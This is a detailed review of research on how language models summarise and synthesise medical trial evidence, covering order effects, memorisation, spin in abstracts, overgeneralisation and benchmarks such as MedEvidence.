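Even a complete abstract may not contain the numbers needed for a meta-analysis. Suppose both abstracts on the heart failure tablet say only that hospital admissions did not differ significantly. That could be true whether the risk ratio in each trial was 0.78, in which case pooling the trials would show a benefit, or exactly 1, in which case it would show none. Readers couldn't tell which from the abstracts.

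Two teams came across this problem while choosing test material. Polzak and colleagues kept a question only if at least 75 per cent of the weight in the reviewers' analysis came from studies whose available text gave figures for both groups and some statistical detail about the difference between them. They most often rejected a question because the abstracts left out the pooled outcome or mentioned it without clear statistics.

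Ha and colleagues had Gemini Flash 2.5 rate whether the conclusion of each of 1,463 meta-analyses could reasonably follow from its studies' abstracts. Only 187, or 13 per cent, averaged above 4 over three runs. The true share may be much higher, because the cut-off was strict and a language model did the judging. Both benchmarks therefore leave out many of the hardest cases, which a summariser would face in ordinary use.

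Missing numbers probably cause further errors through training. If the abstracts give no figures and the reference says that the tablet "probably reduces" admissions, training still rewards the model for predicting "reduces", which it can only guess from the type of treatment or the usual wording of such conclusions. Fine-tuning on thousands of pairs like this may teach a summariser to state findings that its sources do not contain. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. One test would be to train one summariser only on reviews whose abstracts support the conclusion.

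The same cause still affects today's models whenever they work from abstracts. Full texts help, but Polzak and colleagues could obtain and redistribute them for only 114 of the 329 articles in their benchmark.

### Stock conclusions

If a summariser cannot work out the finding, it can still produce a sentence that is common in reviews. Wang and colleagues looked for long phrases that recurred across the conclusions written by the systems they studied. Some seven-word phrases appeared in up to 70 per cent of a system's summaries. Ten-word sequences that recur in several reviews are very rare in human conclusions, but for some systems, more than 80 per cent of summaries contained one.

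The long repeated phrases came from the training data. Up to 90 per cent of them also occurred in the human-written conclusions used for training, and almost none occurred in the trial abstracts. The summarisers also used them far more often than people did, in some cases up to 500 times as often.

Most of these phrases state a finding, so repeating them can make a summary's conclusion wrong. The table gives the share of each system's summaries that contained that system's most frequent eight-word phrase, along with the human ranking for effect direction from the same study (1 is best).

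| System | Most frequent eight-word phrase | Share of summaries | Rank for direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LED-base-16k | "there is insufficient evidence to support or refute" | 9.4% | 1 |
| ITTC-1 | "there is insufficient evidence to support the use" | 18.7% | 3 |
| BART-large | The same | 22.8% | 2 |
| SciSpace | The same | 55.5% | 4 |
| BART (baseline) | "there is insufficient evidence from randomised controlled trials" | 59.1% | 5 |
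| ITTC-2 | "there is insufficient evidence to support the use" | 65.1% | 6 |

The most common phrase of this length in the human-written conclusions, a standard remark about studies still awaiting assessment, appeared in 1.5 per cent of them.

The two rankings are almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.94. A simple count of one phrase ranked the systems for direction much better than ROUGE or Delta-EI did, though there were only six systems and Wang and colleagues did not set out to test this relationship.

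Summarisers may overuse a common phrase because many of them search for the most probable text. Suppose that reviewers end 10 per cent of their conclusions with one fixed sentence and the other 90 per cent with a hundred different sentences, each used 0.9 per cent of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly, but cannot determine from the trials which sentence fits, will write the fixed sentence every time if it always picks the most probable one.

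Stock conclusions can understate the evidence as well as overstate it. The Cochrane-trained models in the *M3* study typically erred by writing "insufficient evidence" when the trials showed an effect. The summariser in the *MS²* study mostly overstated the evidence, reporting a benefit in about half of the cases where the correct verdict was "insufficient evidence". Wang and colleagues' baseline used the *MS²* method but was trained on Cochrane reviews, and it described the evidence as insufficient in well over half of its summaries. The difference probably comes from the conclusions in the training data, since most of the *MS²* references reported a benefit. The two sets of reviews differ in other ways too, so this is not a controlled comparison.

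A large language model that works from a prompt has not had this narrow training, so it should be less prone to repeating the Cochrane phrases, but it can still use stock wording. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) asked eight models medical questions and found that GPT-4o relied heavily on general phrases such as "studies have shown a positive effect" without naming any studies. They suspect that it picked up this style in the last stage of training, when developers adjust a model to people's preferences. Extra medical training can bring back the older problem. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that medical models memorised more of their training text than the general models they came from, including boilerplate as well as useful knowledge.

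### Shuffling the trials

A reviewer who reads the same trials in a different order should reach the same conclusion. DeYoung and colleagues' shuffling experiment tests this, with 100 orders per review for most summarisers and only ten for GPT-4. From p, the fraction of a review's summaries that the classifier labelled "significant", they calculated the entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

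If 80 of the 100 summaries report an effect, p is 0.8 and the entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits. The entropy is 0 if all the summaries agree and 1 if they split evenly. The team found that many of the reviews with a significant meta-analysis had entropies well above zero, so the order of the trials often determined whether a summary reported an effect.

GPT-4 and PlanSum varied less than most of the others. PlanSum varied little because it hardly ever reported a significant effect, and a program that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero. GPT-4's result is more interesting, but it partly reflects being tested on fewer orders. A summariser that changes its finding in 5 per cent of orders has a 60 per cent chance of showing no change across ten random orders, compared with less than 1 per cent across 100.

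The classifier also adds some noise, because it may label two wordings of the same finding differently. But the study ran a parallel test on summaries of critics' film reviews, with a much better measuring tool. Its sentiment scores for human-written summaries correlated at 0.84 with the films' actual ratings. Shuffling the reviews also changed the sentiment of the generated summaries, so a poor classifier cannot account for the whole effect.

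### Removing trials

The second test is whether the conclusion changes when it should. DeYoung and colleagues took 139 reviews with conflicting evidence, ranked the trials in each by weighted effect, and removed enough to flip the result of the meta-analysis from significant to non-significant or the reverse. A summariser that weighs the trials should change its conclusion to match.

GPT-4's labels agreed with the new meta-analysis only 53.0 per cent of the time, compared with 64.0 per cent in the main test, and its macro-F1 fell from 0.628 to 0.511. PlanSum had the highest accuracy, 74.1 per cent, which suggests that about three quarters of the altered reviews had a non-significant result. If so, GPT-4 would have been right much more often by labelling every review "not significant".

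These figures do not prove that GPT-4 ignored the change. The altered reviews may have been harder from the start, because they all had conflicting evidence, whereas only some of those in the main test did. If GPT-4 was tested on about 100 of them, as in the shuffling test, the 11-point fall could also be due to chance. The scores of some trained models barely changed or even improved. LED's macro-F1, for example, rose from 0.490 to 0.510.

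A flip in significance is also an awkward target. Removing one of the two tablet trials makes the pooled result non-significant, but the risk ratio is still 0.78. A sensible reviewer would change "reduces" to "may reduce", and a classifier could easily give both sentences the same label. DeYoung and colleagues thought the summarisers might be detecting some of the added uncertainty, but they still counted the output as wrong if its label did not change.

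The result is again clearer for films. The team deleted 10 to 100 per cent of a film's positive or negative reviews, then compared the sentiment of the summary with that of the remaining reviews. Most models' summaries changed little unless the reviews changed a lot. The sentiment of GPT-4's summaries correlated at 0.68 with that of the remaining reviews, whereas its summaries of the full sets had correlated at 0.90 with the films' ratings.

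DeYoung and colleagues say they can only speculate about the reasons. One possibility is that losing the most strongly positive or negative documents makes the task harder. Another is that the model memorised the original conclusion in training and repeats it even after the evidence for it has been removed. Memorisation would help a model in the main test and hurt it in this one, which is the pattern GPT-4 showed. It is less likely for the 2020 BART models, because Wallace and colleagues searched the text BART was first trained on and found none of their reference summaries.

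### Order effects in newer models

The order of the input still affects more recent models, although most of the evidence comes from related tasks. The study closest to trial evidence is *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026), which tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each question came with one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. On average, the models answered correctly 82.5 per cent of the time when the supporting page came first and 71.4 per cent when it came second. Reversing the pages changed 11.4 to 25.2 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

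The models could give opposite answers, each with high probability, when the order of the pages changed. For the question of whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B gave "yes" a probability of almost 1 with the pages in one order and almost 0 in the other. A user who saw only one answer would have no warning that it depended on the order.

The newest model in the study, Qwen3.5-9B, had a gap of only 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. It still changed about 105 of its 920 answers, but 62 became wrong and 43 became right, so the changes nearly cancelled out. A small difference in accuracy can therefore hide many changed answers. The study used consumer web pages instead of trial reports. Han and colleagues also turned off the Qwen models' reasoning mode, so a model that works through the evidence first might do better.

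Models that receive evidence about a patient step by step show a similar weakness. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), reordering the same evidence changed between 29.0 and 52.9 per cent of final diagnoses, partly because models gave a diagnosis before they had received everything. When both runs in a pair had received all the reordered evidence, their diagnoses differed in 6.2 to 20.6 per cent of pairs, excluding one model that usually answered too early. This lower range is the better guide for a summariser, which normally receives all its trials before it starts to write.

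Which part of the input most influences the output depends on the task. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that summaries of several news articles were closest in meaning to the article placed first. With longer inputs, models often make less use of the middle. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) placed the one document that answered a question among 19 others, and most models did better when it was near the beginning or the end. That test required only one document, but a review needs all of them. A summariser that neglects the middle of a list of 20 trials would give some of them less weight than their precision deserves, and the reader would not know which.

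In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025), models without extra training drew too little of their evidence from the middle of long documents. Training them on shuffled documents could reduce this bias, but they then cited lower-quality evidence than they did after ordinary training.

Models newer than BART still have this fault. However, none of these studies repeats the shuffling test on clinical trials with the strongest current models, so we do not know how often the fault would change the conclusion of a real review today.

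### Memory against evidence

Newer models could have memorised reviews from their training data. Vladika and colleagues searched the open training data of one model, OLMo 2, and found the name of Cochrane's journal 144,493 times. The data included all the reviews in their study, and older reviews tended to appear more often.

They then asked eight models questions from 16,501 Cochrane reviews, without supplying any evidence, and had them answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". For 512 of the questions, the verdict had changed when reviewers updated the review. On these, the models gave the outdated verdict between 32 and 41 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. The full set gives better evidence that the models relied on memory, because they did worse on reviews from after 2016 than on those from any earlier year. All the models'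 training data ran until 2023, so a lack of access cannot explain most of that drop, though recent questions may also be harder.

A model that saw a paper in training may still be unable to recall its results. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 marked 14 of 180 papers as remembered but did not give the correct effect size for any of those 14, even within a generous margin. These were social science papers, and models may recall famous medical reviews better.

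A model may instead have learned roughly which treatments work. To measure this, Ha and colleagues had models write the conclusion of a meta-analysis from its title alone, from its title with step-by-step reasoning, from the true abstracts of its studies, and from abstracts with reversed findings. The scores are out of 5.

| Model | Title alone | Title, with reasoning | True abstracts | Reversed abstracts |
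|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 2.10 | 2.90 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| o4-mini | 2.00 | 2.70 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 1.80 | 2.17 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 27B | 1.60 | 1.77 | 2.58 | 0.98 |

O4-mini did almost as well without the studies as with them. A good score on true abstracts is therefore weak evidence that a model used the abstracts, since it might have written much the same conclusion from memory. But the last column shows that the models did use them, because when the abstracts were false, the models followed the text rather than relying on the title.

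In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 of Polzak and colleagues' questions, with the trial reports, and replaced the real treatment throughout with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a poison, so a model might read trials showing that heroin or a bowling ball improved patients' health. Nine models mostly gave the answer that the altered trials supported. Even when the prompt told them to be sceptical, "uncertain" answers rose by an average of less than 13 percentage points for every model.

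The team also traced how one model, Qwen2.5-7B, represented the word "toaster" internally as it read such reports. After about six mentions, the representation looked like that of a real treatment. This is a single case, but like the answers, it suggests that the model relies first on what it knows about toasters and then on the text.

Both experiments are evidence against memory as the main cause when the trials all agree. They are less informative about conflicting trials, where a model has to weigh one result against another and its expectations could affect the conclusion. The removal test did use conflicting trials, but GPT-4 may have seen the reviews during training. Repeating the test with reviews published after a model's training ended would rule out recall of the original conclusion. Any remaining failure would have to come from how the model weighs the trials or from its prior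 expectations about the treatment.

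## Do language models pass on the optimism of trial authors?

Many trial reports contain spin, which is wording that makes the treatment sound better than the results justify. A summariser that follows its sources closely, as the models in Mo and colleagues' experiment mostly did, will repeat the spin along with the findings. Language models can also overstate a finding that the authors reported carefully. These two errors can look the same in a summary, but they need different tests.

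### A trial with no clear winner

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates spin with a trial of 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The trial compared two drugs, treatment A and comparator B, and its main outcome was the time until the cancer progressed. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of progression in the two groups, was 0.92, so the rate was 8 per cent lower with treatment A. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 1.14 (p = 0.43), so the result is compatible with a rate anywhere from 26 per cent lower to 14 per cent higher.

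The trial's authors concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as comparator B, with results "slightly favoring" A. A high p-value does not show that A is at least as effective. To show that one drug is no worse than another, researchers normally set the largest acceptable loss of effectiveness in advance and check that the confidence interval excludes it, but this abstract mentions no such limit. The authors also highlighted a secondary outcome, how long responses lasted, on which treatment A did significantly better.

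In a neutral version of the abstract, written for an experiment on clinicians, the conclusion is that treatment A "was not more effective" than comparator B. This version drops some favourable figures and adds two results missing from the original, including the death rates (35 per cent with treatment A and 34 per cent with comparator B). Strictly, its conclusion is also too strong, because the interval does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. It would be safer to say that the trial did not show a difference.

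### How common spin is, and whom it influences

*Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) examined 72 trials published in December 2006 in which the result for the primary outcome, the one the trial was mainly meant to test, was not significant. Two readers found spin in the conclusions of 42 abstracts (58 per cent) and in the results sections of 27 (38 per cent).

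Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019) found a similar rate in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, with spin in 53 of 93 abstracts (57 per cent). *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) reports a lower rate, 25 of 71 trials (35 per cent). The most common form in those trials was optimistic language, such as calling a non-significant result "encouraging". The two higher figures cover only trials that missed their primary outcome, so the share among all trials must be lower.

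Reviews can contain spin too. *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* (2025) used a language model to screen abstracts and found possible or probable spin in 66 of 134 meta-analyses, a slightly higher rate than in trials. If that is typical, some of the human-written conclusions that researchers use as reference summaries are too optimistic.

*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron, Altman and colleagues, 2014) describes a randomised trial with 300 clinicians that tested whether spin changes what readers believe. Half read a cancer abstract with spin and half read a neutral version, and each clinician rated the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10. Spin raised the average rating by 0.71 points, with an interval from 0.07 to 1.35. The clinicians who read spun abstracts also rated the trials as less rigorous,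 by 0.59 points, so some may have noticed the slant and still thought better of the treatment.

Spin had a larger effect on patients and their carers. In Boutron, Haneef and colleagues' *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories* (2019), spin in stories about late-stage randomised trials raised their average benefit rating from 4.9 to 7.2.

### Twenty-two models read the same abstracts

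Yun and colleagues tested 22 language models on the material from the 2014 experiment, which consisted of 30 cancer abstracts with spin and a neutral version of each. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven models with extra medical training.

One prompt defined spin and asked whether an abstract contained it. The models were right 67 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, classifying 58 of the 60 abstracts correctly (97 per cent). Models scoring close to 50 per cent gave the same answer for every abstract. Medical training did not help, since the specialist models averaged 63 per cent and the general open models 64 per cent.

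In separate prompts, the models answered the questions that the clinicians had answered, including the one about benefit.

| Readers | What they read | Rise in benefit rating with spin |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Cancer abstracts | 0.71 |
| Patients and carers | News stories about late-stage randomised trials | 2.3 |
| 22 models, average | Cancer abstracts | 3.38 |
| BioMedGPT 7B (smallest rise) | Cancer abstracts | 1.24 |
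| AlpaCare 7B (largest rise) | Cancer abstracts | 6.05 |

Every model's scores shifted more than the clinicians' did. For BioMedGPT the difference may be due to chance, because its shift of 1.24 lies inside the clinicians' interval. Models and clinicians may also use the scale differently, and a model that uses the whole scale will show larger shifts than a reader who stays near the middle. The two versions of an abstract differ in some of their facts, so even a perfect reader might score them differently. But the clinicians read the same pairs, and the models' average shift was nearly five times as large as theirs.

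### Why detecting spin did not protect the ratings

Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised almost every spun abstract, yet its benefit ratings were 2.50 points higher for these abstracts than for those without spin. All six models with a detection accuracy above 80 per cent also gave spun abstracts higher benefit ratings, and their ratings generally shifted more than the clinicians' did.

The prompts explain at least part of this. The detection prompt described typical spin, such as emphasis on a secondary outcome or a subgroup of patients. The rating prompt did not mention spin and required a number without any explanation, so the model had no written step in which to compare the authors' conclusion with the p-value. The model also could not use its answer to the detection question, which was in a separate prompt.

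A more specific question gets better results. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, asked three OpenAI models whether 250 cancer trials had met their primary outcome. Given the title and abstract, GPT-4o was right 93 per cent of the time. In the study by Yun and colleagues, GPT-4o's benefit ratings rose by 3.13 points with spin. It could usually work out whether a trial had succeeded, but its opinion of the treatment still depended heavily on the authors' wording. (The comparison is loose, because many of the 250 abstracts probably contained no spin.)

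The best of the three models, o1, scored 97 per cent with the title and abstract and 92 per cent with the conclusions alone. Koechli and colleagues looked at ten trials that o1 wrongly called positive from the conclusions but correctly called negative from the full abstract:

- Six conclusions did not mention the primary outcome.
- One reported an improvement in a subgroup.
- One mixed primary and secondary outcomes without saying which was which.
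- Two named the better treatment clearly, but o1 could not tell that it was the comparison rather than the treatment on trial.

The last two are not spin, and a doctor who knew the drugs would have understood them. The other eight show why a summariser should not rely on the conclusions alone.

Some spin cannot be detected even from a full abstract. If researchers replace a disappointing primary outcome with a more favourable one, readers can discover the switch only by checking the original plan. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, tested language models on one step of that check, deciding whether a planned outcome and a reported one match. A vote among three small open models reached an F1 of 0.78. Older models fine-tuned for the task had scored between 0.87 and 0.90, although on an easier version of the data that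 included duplicates.

### Spin in plain-language summaries

To test summaries as well as ratings out of ten, Yun and colleagues had all 22 models rewrite the 60 abstracts in language a ten-year-old could understand. Three of the models then judged the rewrites by answering the same question about benefit. The middle column below shows each judge's shift on the original abstracts.

| Judge | Shift on the abstracts | Shift on the plain-language summaries |
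|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.57 | 3.59 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4.40 | 4.32 |

Treatments looked clearly better in the summaries of spun abstracts than in those of neutral ones. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B summarised a spun and a neutral abstract of a trial in children with leukaemia. It wrote in its summary of the spun abstract that survival was about the same in both groups, but later that using treatment A "was a good thing for survival". It wrote in its summary of the neutral abstract that treatment A was no better than the regular medicine.

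The size of the effect is much less certain, because the models that judged the summaries are also susceptible to spin. The shift depended mainly on which model judged the summaries and hardly at all on which model wrote them, so the experiment cannot show which summarisers pass on the most spin. The two columns of figures are nearly equal, which might mean that simplifying an abstract leaves its spin intact, or that the judges respond strongly to any upbeat wording and miss smaller differences. Yun and colleagues leave open whether the models amplified the spin.

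No patients rated the summaries. Researchers could adapt the 2019 experiment on news stories by randomly assigning patients to read a summary of either a spun abstract or its neutral version, then comparing their ratings.

### Prompts that reduced the effect

Yun and colleagues tried three changes to the rating prompt. All three included the definition of spin and told the model to be more sceptical of abstracts that contained it. The first also correctly stated whether the abstract contained spin. The second gave the model's own earlier answer to that question, right or wrong. The third asked the model to decide whether the abstract contained spin and then rate the benefit in the same response.

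| Model | Original prompt | Correct label | Model's own label | Detect, then rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.50 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.40 | 3.97 | 4.10 | 2.10 |
| Med42 70B | 4.83 | 3.70 | 4.50 | 3.60 |
| AlpaCare 7B | 6.05 | 1.60 | 4.33 | -1.29 |
| Average of all 22 | 3.38 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 1.14 |

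Having the models detect spin and rate the treatment in one response worked best. It reduced the shift for every model and brought it below the clinicians' 0.71 for five of the 22. AlpaCare overcorrected and rated treatments lower when the abstract contained spin.

This prompt did better than the correct label, which is odd because many of the models were poor at detecting spin. The prompt may have made them more likely to treat any text as spin. If a model answers "yes, this is spin" for both versions and lowers both scores, the gap between the scores can shrink even though the model has not told the versions apart.

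In the paper's one example with actual scores, the trial tested an addition to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. The addition made no significant difference over the whole trial (p = 0.143), but the spun abstract highlighted a subgroup with a one-sided p-value of 0.035, which would be about 0.07 by the usual two-sided test. With the original prompt, GPT-4o Mini gave the spun abstract 7 and the neutral one 3. When it had to detect spin first, it gave them 4 and 2. The spun abstract's score fell more, so general scepticism does not fully explain the change in this case. The averages for all the models are differences between scores, so they don't show how often this was true.

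Yun and colleagues got less encouraging results in a second test, which used 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research that other researchers had identified as spun. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions. The average shift with the original prompt was 1.99, smaller than in the first test, perhaps because GPT-4o removed less of the spin than human editors would have. Correct labels reduced the shift to 1.05. The models' own labels had no effect (2.00), which is unsurprising given that their detection accuracy had dropped to 60 per cent. Detecting and rating together still helped, but less than with the cancer abstracts. No clinicians rated this set, so it has no human benchmark.

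### Claims broader than the study

Spin comes from the trial's authors, but a model can also overstate a result that they described carefully. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The sources were 200 abstracts, half of them from leading medical journals, and 100 full reports of clinical studies.

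They counted a text as generalised if any of its conclusions took one of three forms:

- A generic statement describes a whole category without saying how many members it applies to, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- A present-tense statement turns what happened in the study into something that happens now.
- An action-guiding statement recommends doing something.

Two researchers coded the texts. A third coded 100 of them as a check, without knowing where each text came from. Peters and Chin-Yee report good agreement (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95).

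Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were generalised. The table shows how many of the summaries were generalised for each prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee tested some models with only the simple request.

| Model | Simple request | "Step by step" | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | | |
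| Llama 2 70B | 51 | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | | |

Peters and Chin-Yee report most of their comparisons as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. With the simple request, 65% of ChatGPT-4o summaries were generalised, compared with 20% of the original abstracts. The odds were therefore 65/35 and 20/80, which gives an odds ratio of 7.4, although the summaries were generalised only just over three times as often. The study's regression, which adjusts for prompts and other settings, gives odds ratios of 9 for ChatGPT-4o, 39 for Llama 3.3 and 2 for all the models together.

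They also compared summaries of the full reports with those that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The human summaries were not significantly more general than the reports. For GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek combined, the odds ratio for generalisation relative to the human summaries was 4.85, with an interval from 3.06 to 7.70. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as "five times more likely", which overstates the difference. If 30 per cent of the human summaries were generalised, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 68 per cent of the generated ones were, a little over twice as many.

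Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalised summary, with an odds ratio of 1.90 compared with the simple request (interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this is like thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they did not test the idea. Another possibility is that the request for accuracy produced longer summaries, which would have had more chances to include a broad claim, and one such claim is enough to make a whole text count as generalised. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, producing fewer generalised summaries when told to avoid inaccuracies.

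The odds of a generalised summary were 76 per cent lower when temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, was 0 rather than 0.7.

### How serious the broadening is

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that what counts as a mistake depends on what a summary is for. The study's examples support him to some extent. In one, the authors wrote that bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers, and DeepSeek changed this to "is associated". Few doctors would call that an error. By the study's standard, a correct review conclusion such as "The tablet probably reduces hospital admissions in adults with heart failure" would also count as generalised, because it is in the present tense.

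Other examples are plainly worse. A paper on a diabetes trial concluded that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people who might also be taking other drugs for the disease. Llama 3.3 called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option", which drops the doses, the comparison and the time limit, and adds a claim about safety.

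The counts do not show how many of the broader claims were of this kind. Peters and Chin-Yee published a breakdown only for the older models. Given the simple request, GPT-4 Turbo introduced generic statements in 51 of 200 summaries, present-tense statements in 41 and recommendations in five. Recommendations, the form most likely to change what a doctor does, were rare for all four older models.

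Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements can be justified and that they did not check which ones were. They argue that someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the study's authors concluded, so the original text is the right standard. That is reasonable for a summary of one study, but it would not work for a systematic review, whose authors are supposed to draw a general conclusion from the trials.

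The evidence that Claude models were free of the problem is weaker than the paper suggests. In the regression, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not differ significantly from the original abstracts (p = 0.064) but ChatGPT-4.5 did (p = 0.047), although the two models had almost the same number of generalised summaries, 40 and 41. The p-value for ChatGPT-4.5 is also above the threshold of 0.025 that the researchers had set to allow for multiple tests. Comparing each abstract directly with its summary is more informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened 22 abstracts and narrowed two (McNemar's test, p well below 0.001). The number of generalised summaries doubled from Claude 2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

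### Inherited or added

The breast cancer trial can show how the two kinds of overstatement combine. The summaries in this table are invented.

| Source | Summary | Inherited | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spun abstract | "Treatment A was at least as effective as comparator B." | Yes | No |
| Neutral abstract | "Treatment A is an effective option for women with breast cancer." | No | Yes |
| Spun abstract | "Treatment A works better than comparator B." | Yes | Yes |

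Neither study could have detected all three. Peters and Chin-Yee compare each summary with its source, so the first summary would count as faithful. Yun and colleagues compare the outputs from two versions of the same abstract, so they would miss even a large exaggeration if it were equal in both.

To test for overstatement from both the model and the trial authors' wording, a study would use pairs of spun and neutral abstracts and check every summary against the trial's numerical results. Overstatement in the summaries of neutral abstracts must come from the model. Any extra overstatement in the summaries of spun abstracts would show the effect of the authors' wording, including any tendency of the model to amplify it.

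A program that compares a summary with the abstract can catch spin the model added, but not spin it copied from the abstract. Copied spin matters even more when a summariser combines several trials. Random errors in ten abstracts would partly cancel out, but spin nearly always favours the new treatment, so ten spun abstracts would push the conclusion in that direction. Neither study tested this, since both used one source at a time.

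The two kinds may also become harder to tell apart as researchers use language models to write their own papers. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8 per cent rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use. The study does not claim that the same has happened in other fields. If it does happen in medicine, summarisers will pass on overstatements that another model added.

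### Which models the tests cover

The models in both main studies are now old. Yun and colleagues tested nothing newer than the Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 generation. Peters and Chin-Yee collected their last summaries in March 2025, from models that included ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. Their finding that newer models generalised more than older ones therefore covers only models up to early 2025, and we cannot assume that it holds for current systems.

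*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) offers some evidence from a related task. It found that reasoning models, GPT-5 in particular, were indistinguishable from experts at extracting and appraising evidence from cancer research papers. But it lists criticising methods and identifying contradictions among the areas that still need work. Spotting spin requires identifying contradictions, because the reader has to notice that the trial authors' conclusion does not match their numbers.

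## Do recent language models reach the same conclusions as review authors?

A model can overstate the findings of a single trial, and combining trials whose results may conflict, as review authors do, is harder. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether prompted language models reach the same conclusions as those authors when given the same studies. The models have changed so fast that a score from 2025 describes only the models of that year.

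### The first tests

In *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)*, Shaib, Li and colleagues (2023) first had GPT-3 summarise 100 reports of individual trials, all too recent to be in its training data. Three people with medical training rated every summary. Most summaries were coherent and gave the key result. When GPT-3 went wrong, it usually left out a detail or made a minor mistake.

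The team then tested GPT-3 on 50 Cochrane reviews. For about 41 per cent of them, the abstracts were too long to fit into a single prompt, so the team had GPT-3 summarise each abstract separately and then asked it what the summaries showed as a whole. Three other experts found that most of GPT-3's conclusions followed from those summaries, but more than half of the conclusions disagreed with those of the review authors. Most of GPT-3's conclusions reported some benefit from the treatment. GPT-3 also copied heavily from the single-trial summaries, which may explain how a conclusion could be faithful to its input and still wrong.

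Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, set an easier task, because the models summarised reviews that had already combined the trials. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT the abstracts of 53 Cochrane reviews with the authors' conclusions removed. When ChatGPT received only a review's objectives and main results, fewer than 10 per cent of its summaries contained a factual inconsistency. It made more errors when given the rest of the abstract as well, even though this added only background and methods.

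Some errors misstated how certain the evidence was, and they did not always favour the treatment. One review found moderate-certainty evidence that adding a procedure inside the blood vessels to ordinary medical care raised the short-term risk of stroke and death. The generated summary described this evidence as low-quality, which played down the harm.

The models of 2023 could therefore summarise one trial and mostly restate the results of a finished review, but they were weaker at combining the results of several trials into a conclusion.

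### 284 questions with known answers

Polzak and colleagues built their 2025 benchmark, MedEvidence, to test that step alone. Three annotators with one to five years of graduate education turned individual findings from 100 Cochrane reviews published between 2014 and 2024 into 284 questions, spending about 20 minutes on each. For example, one review found that two doses of a cholera vaccine reduced cases over two years. The question was whether the risk with the vaccine was higher than, lower than or the same as with a placebo, and the correct answer was "lower". The models received the studies behind each finding but not the review.

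DeepSeek V3 scored highest, with 62.4 per cent of its answers correct (95% interval 56 to 68). GPT-4.1 scored 60.4 per cent (54 to 67), which is too close to rank the two. All 24 models missed the same 53 questions, nearly one in five.

The scoring program accepted an answer only if it exactly matched one of the five options. It rejected one of DeepSeek V3's answers because the model had put asterisks around "Lower". Eight models, mostly small or medically trained, gave a valid answer less than 60 per cent of the time. But on average only 58 per cent of the valid answers were correct, so formatting was not the main problem.

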